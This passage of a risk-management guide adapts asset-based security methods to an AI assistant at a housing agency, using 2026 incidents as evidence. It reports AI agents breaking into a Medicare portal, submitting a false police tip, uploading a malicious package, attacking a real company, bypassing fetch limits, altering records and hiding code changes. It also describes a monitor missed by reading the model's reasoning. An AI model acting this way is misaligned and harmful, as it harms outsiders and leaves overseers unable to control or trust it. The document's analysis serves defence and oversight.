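Regulation 2023/2841 applies to the Commission and other EU bodies, including those that use ITSRM². It doesn't apply to a national housing agency, although national law under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, may impose similar duties. The text published by the Council of the EU gave each EU body 15 months to set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023) dates the regulation's entry into force to 7 January 2024, so the deadline passed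 in April 2025. Article 8 requires EU bodies' security measures to address, among other areas, an inventory of ICT assets, but systems that handle EU classified information are largely outside the regulation's scope.

EU bodies must also send an early warning to CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. An EU body with a similar assistant should decide in advance who judges whether an agent's mistake is significant, because 24 hours leaves little time to work out which of three teams is responsible.

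## Where AI components differ from conventional IT assets

The housing agency assessed its assistant with a method made for servers, databases and software. It had to stretch the method in places, for instance by checking the model against threats to personnel and filing prompt injection under social engineering. Such adjustments may be enough, or they may hide differences the method can't record. Where they aren't enough, the agency could add a field to its register, use a second method alongside the current one, or give up the asset-based approach.

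### Harm without a flaw

After a database leak, investigators can usually identify the fault, such as a missing update, a wrong setting or a stolen password. They may find no such fault when a model drafts an unlawful refusal of housing support. The model's weights may match the supplier's release, the search may have returned the right passages, and the servers may have run normally.

Safety engineers are used to harm of this sort. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, stresses that a system can be dangerous while it meets its specification. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if another road user would then have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The housing agency has specified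 only the assistant's task, which is to draft a decision from the documents in the case file. No rule stops the assistant from recommending refusal over a missing payslip that nobody has asked the applicant for.

However, asset-based methods don't require a flaw. MAGERIT has an entry for user errors, such as a payroll clerk overwriting the wrong column, which don't imply that the user is defective. ITSRM² makes it especially easy to assess a risk without a flaw because its formula has no term for vulnerabilities. The analyst can give the unlawful refusal a frequency and a consequence without naming any weakness in the model.

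The frequency is harder to justify than the entry itself. Disks fail roughly at random, so last year's failure rate is a fair guide to next year's. Software fails systematically, whenever certain conditions occur, so Khlaaf considers techniques based on random component failures unsuitable for AI. In the agency's trial, the assistant picked the wrong cases in two of 200 requests. Suppose both errors came from the four requests in which two landlords had the same surname. The error rate is then 50% for such requests and zero for the rest. If the agency takes over a neighbouring town and such requests rise from 2% to 4% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 2% even though the model has not changed. The agency would then expect a serious error every two years instead of every four.

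Next to each score, the agency could add a field recording the languages, document types and kinds of request that the tests covered. Khlaaf recommends borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. Evidence that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather doesn't cover city streets or snow. Using the component outside the recorded conditions would reopen the assessment, just as a new model version does.

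### Weaknesses that no update removes

An administrator can close the hole in Milvus's management port by installing the fixed version, then enter the date in the register. No update removes a model's tendency to follow instructions in documents. Van hamme and colleagues expect defences to make a successful prompt injection less likely but not impossible, so a treatment plan that gives this weakness a closing date would be inaccurate.

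Organisations already manage a similar weakness in their staff. A fraudster can phone a payroll clerk, pose as a colleague and ask to change the colleague's bank account. Training helps, but employers also limit what a deceived clerk can do, for example by requiring a second signature or a call back to the number on file. The agency's list of approved email recipients works the same way.

An attacker can practise on the same model for weeks without the agency noticing, whereas a fraudster may get only a few calls before a clerk becomes suspicious and warns colleagues. A model with fixed weights also doesn't learn from these attempts. But the agency can run 10,000 test attacks on a new model version before anyone uses it, which no employer could do with a clerk.

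A permanent weakness also means that the risk adds up over the years. On the agency's lower estimate, before treatment, hostile letters had an 18% chance of causing a leak within a year. If nothing changed, the chance of at least one leak in five years would be

$$1 - 0.82^5 \approx 63\%$$

A manager who renews the acceptance every March would see only the 18%.

The risk register needs a new field rather than a new method. The field should mark each weakness as either fixable, with a date for the fix, or permanent, with the measure that limits the damage. For a permanent weakness, the register should also show the risk owner the estimated chance of harm over the system's planned lifetime.

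### An asset that is also a threat source

ITSRM² lists adversaries and supporting assets in separate catalogues, and in a typical scenario an adversary does harm through an asset. Several incidents in 2026 are hard to describe this way because the AI agent was both the adversary and the asset.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without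 an account or password.

The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, or deleted any data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for unauthorised access to government websites during internal training and evaluation. The task was ordinary desk research, and neither account mentions an outside attacker.

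Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

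According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false witness report through a Philadelphia police form on a site about unsolved murders. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of this and the other cases minimal.

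Incidents in cyber tests show that an agent can do harm during a legitimate task, but they don't give a frequency the housing agency could use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. But that rate comes from a test in which the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and cyber safeguards switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes another cyber test, in which OpenAI's models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face.

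Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for a review in September and found only four incidents of comparable severity. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, so most of the others probably offered no opportunity for such an incident.

The housing assistant has no web browser or command line, so it couldn't repeat the Medicare breach, but it could still get around a restriction inside the agency. If a caseworker asks for an applicant's income and the current file has no payslip, the assistant could search all passages and find the figure in the file of the applicant's former partner. The caseworker would then get a correct answer from a file they have no right to open.

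In ITSRM², the agency should score this as an accidental threat, by its frequency. It can count such events, but it has no basis for treating its own assistant as an adversary with an interest in case files. Suppose the assistant fails to find the requested information 500 times a year, looks elsewhere in 1% of those cases, and one such search in five ends in a restricted file. That makes

$$500 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$$

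event a year, or a threat level of 7 to 8 on the agency's scale.

Staff already have the same double role of asset and threat source. The register lists caseworkers as a supporting asset, although one of them might look up a neighbour's file and so become what security specialists call an insider. The analyst enters staff once in the register and names them again as the threat source in some scenarios. The agency can treat the agent the same way if it adds a field that marks components able to choose their own actions.

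### How far the insider comparison holds

Measures that restrict an employee's access also work on an agent, whatever caused the harmful action. Measures that depend on what an employee has to lose carry over less well. A caseworker who reads a neighbour's file risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, but an agent has no contract, salary or career. Employers also rely on unwritten rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness report, but a temporary worker with the same instructions would presumably have realised that they didn't permit this.

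Instructions have some effect. In one incident in the September review, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of a security exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Stating in the system prompt which files and recipients are off limits is therefore worthwhile, even though only software can enforce these limits.

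Many copies of a model can run at the same time and share the same fault. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs all attacked the same company. Shared faults can weaken a standard measure against insiders, a check by a second person. If two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong updates and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first model, with the same blind spots, they could miss close to 10%.

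Even a separate monitor may not be independent of the model it checks. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. A check on the housing assistant's updates should start from the applicant's original documents, not the assistant's explanation.

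Copies of a model can also behave differently from one run to the next, so one good decision is weak evidence of how the model will behave. An internal Anthropic model stopped an attack after concluding that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the scenario from various points, the model continued the attack in most runs. An employer might reasonably trust an employee more after such a decision, but the agency would have to repeat the test many times with the same model version. If a version turns out to be faulty, the agency has to stop every session that uses it, which is a bigger step than suspending one employee.

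Investigators of insider cases often look for a motive, such as debt or a grudge. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. It blames biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify going ahead, and recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. But case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include one agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. The housing agency shouldn't rule out concealment, but it should first score scenarios where the assistant goes too far to complete a legitimate request.

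Anthropic's investigation also shows the risk of relying on an AI model's explanation of its own actions. In July, the company reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company regretted making such a strong claim based on what the model had said about its own beliefs. After an incident, the housing agency should reconstruct events from tool calls and access logs, and treat the assistant's own account as a lead to check.

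Analysts therefore can't simply copy mitigation factors from staff scenarios when scoring the agent. A signed confidentiality agreement might justify cutting the threat level for a caseworker by 20%, but it doesn't justify any cut for the agent.

### Harm outside the three properties

Suppose the assistant misreads the guidance and tells a caseworker that students can't receive housing support. Nobody has changed the guidance or read anything without permission, and the assistant answered within seconds. The agency can record the error as a loss of integrity in the process of deciding applications, but this uses "integrity" more broadly than its meaning of "no unauthorised change".

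Unfair treatment is even harder to capture. The assistant might recommend refusal for 12% of applicants whose letters are translations and 8% of comparable applicants whose letters aren't. Each draft may look defensible on its own. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is 1.3 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A triplet of asset, property and component would not prompt an analyst to make this comparison.

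An agent can also harm outsiders without damaging any of its operator's assets. Anthropic lost no data when its model sent the false tip, and OpenAI would have had no reason to list an Australian statistics portal in its asset register. Such harm can go unnoticed for a long time because organisations mostly set up alerts to protect their own assets.

| Event | False police tip | Medicare portal |
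|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The developer discovers or records it | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| The developer tells the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |

Information Age reports that staff first saw OpenAI's email warning about Medicare the day after it arrived, during a daily check of a public mailbox, and that the prime minister's office learned of the breach eight days later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as calling the incident "obviously unacceptable". The housing agency could have to send or receive such a warning, so it needs a mailbox that someone reads every day and a rule about who informs the director.

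ITSRM² already covers part of this problem because its impact ratings include harm to the people whose data a system processes. A wrongful refusal can therefore have a serious consequence in the assessment even if it doesn't harm the agency. But police officers who spend a week on a false tip aren't data subjects of the company whose agent sent it. Analysts also rate impact only after they have identified a scenario, and they look for scenarios by asking how each asset could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

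Khlaaf explains this gap by the different aims of security, which protects a system from its environment, and safety, which protects the environment from the system. Safety engineers start from *hazards*, conditions that can lead to harm, and Khlaaf treats a security threat as one type of hazard. On this view, the agency's threat list would be part of a longer list of hazards that also included "the assistant gives wrong advice about eligibility".

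A new field in the risk register may be enough to cover harm to outsiders. For each permission that lets the agent send or submit something, the field should list who outside the agency could be harmed and how they can report a problem. Wrong and unfair decisions need a second assessment method that starts from harm to people. The agency may be able to extend its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing of personal data. The results should go into the same risk register so that the director doesn't have to compare two rankings.

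### Low scores in an unsafe system

Approved decisions become part of the case files, so the agency's indexing job adds them to the vector store. This lets caseworkers look up how colleagues decided similar cases, but it also lets errors spread. Suppose one approved decision miscounts a student's income. On average, the assistant retrieves it for three later cases, and caseworkers approve the repeated error in 40% of them. Each wrong decision then leads to

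$$3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$$

new ones, and after ten rounds the agency has made about 32 wrong decisions. If caseworkers approved the error in only 30% of cases, the factor would be 0.9 and the expected total would stay below 10.

An analyst could reasonably give every component in this loop a low risk score. The model makes few mistakes, the indexing job copies texts correctly, the search finds relevant passages and the caseworkers catch most errors. But whether an error spreads or dies out depends on all four together, and the factor of 1.2 does not appear in any row of the register.

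Khlaaf similarly criticises failure modes and effects analysis, a hardware safety technique that examines how each part can fail, for missing failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. The criticism doesn't apply directly to ITSRM², in which the analyst models the connections between components before identifying risks. But each triplet then names only one supporting asset, so the analyst can still easily overlook those connections.

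Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trace an attacker's capabilities from asset to asset, even where one agent's output becomes part of another's input. They also argue that starting with assets is more practical. An analyst who starts from a particular attack has to examine the product again for each new one, while an analyst who has worked out how each weakness affects the assets can reuse the results, which helps when new attacks appear every month. However, their scheme describes what an attacker can do, so it does not cover an error that spreads without an attacker.

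The event-based approach in ISO/IEC 27005 could find the loop if someone in the workshop thinks of it. Khlaaf proposes a more systematic search for hazards, based on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. The analyst describes the operating conditions under five headings: the application, the users and other people involved, the ways harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets. The existing register would fit under the last heading. The scores would be no more reliable, because Khlaaf also combines probability with severity and does not specify how to estimate the probability for an AI system.

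System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on how a system is controlled. Khlaaf names it as one technique for analysing what emerges from complex interactions. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process, through which actions and with what feedback. For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe and looks for possible causes.

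The housing agency could apply this to the moment when a caseworker approves a draft decision.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example | Where the asset-based method might find it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | A correct draft waits until the applicant misses a rent payment | Deciding applications, availability |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The caseworker approves a draft that repeats an earlier error | Deciding applications, integrity |
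| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The caseworker approves a draft based on a search, before the nightly job has indexed that morning's payslip | No obvious place, as every component works as planned |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A general approval for routine updates stays valid after the guidance changes | Permission to update a case, if somebody reviews its conditions |

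Findings like the missing payslip justify the extra work. This one is also easy to fix, because the application can show the date of the newest indexed document beside each draft and warn the caseworker about documents uploaded since then.

STPA doesn't rank its findings by likelihood, so the agency would still have to score them. The agency would also need the register to identify which component to change and who is responsible for it. The two methods therefore work best together. To save time, the agency could limit STPA to a few actions with serious consequences, such as approving a decision, changing a case or switching to a new model version.

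Replacement makes more sense if nobody can list the assets at risk. An agent that can write programs and open any website could affect systems its operator has never heard of, as the Medicare breach showed. The operator would do better to start by deciding which systems the agent may reach and blocking the rest. With those limits in place, an asset register becomes manageable again.

Khlaaf's position paper makes a reasoned case for system-level methods, but an argument can't tell the agency how many scenarios its own register has missed. It could find out more with a small experiment. One analyst works from the register and another uses STPA, without seeing each other's results. Suppose they find 30 and 20 scenarios, of which 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 38. If the two searches were independent, the total number of scenarios would be about

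$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

so roughly 12 would still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to find the obvious scenarios and overlook the same obscure ones.
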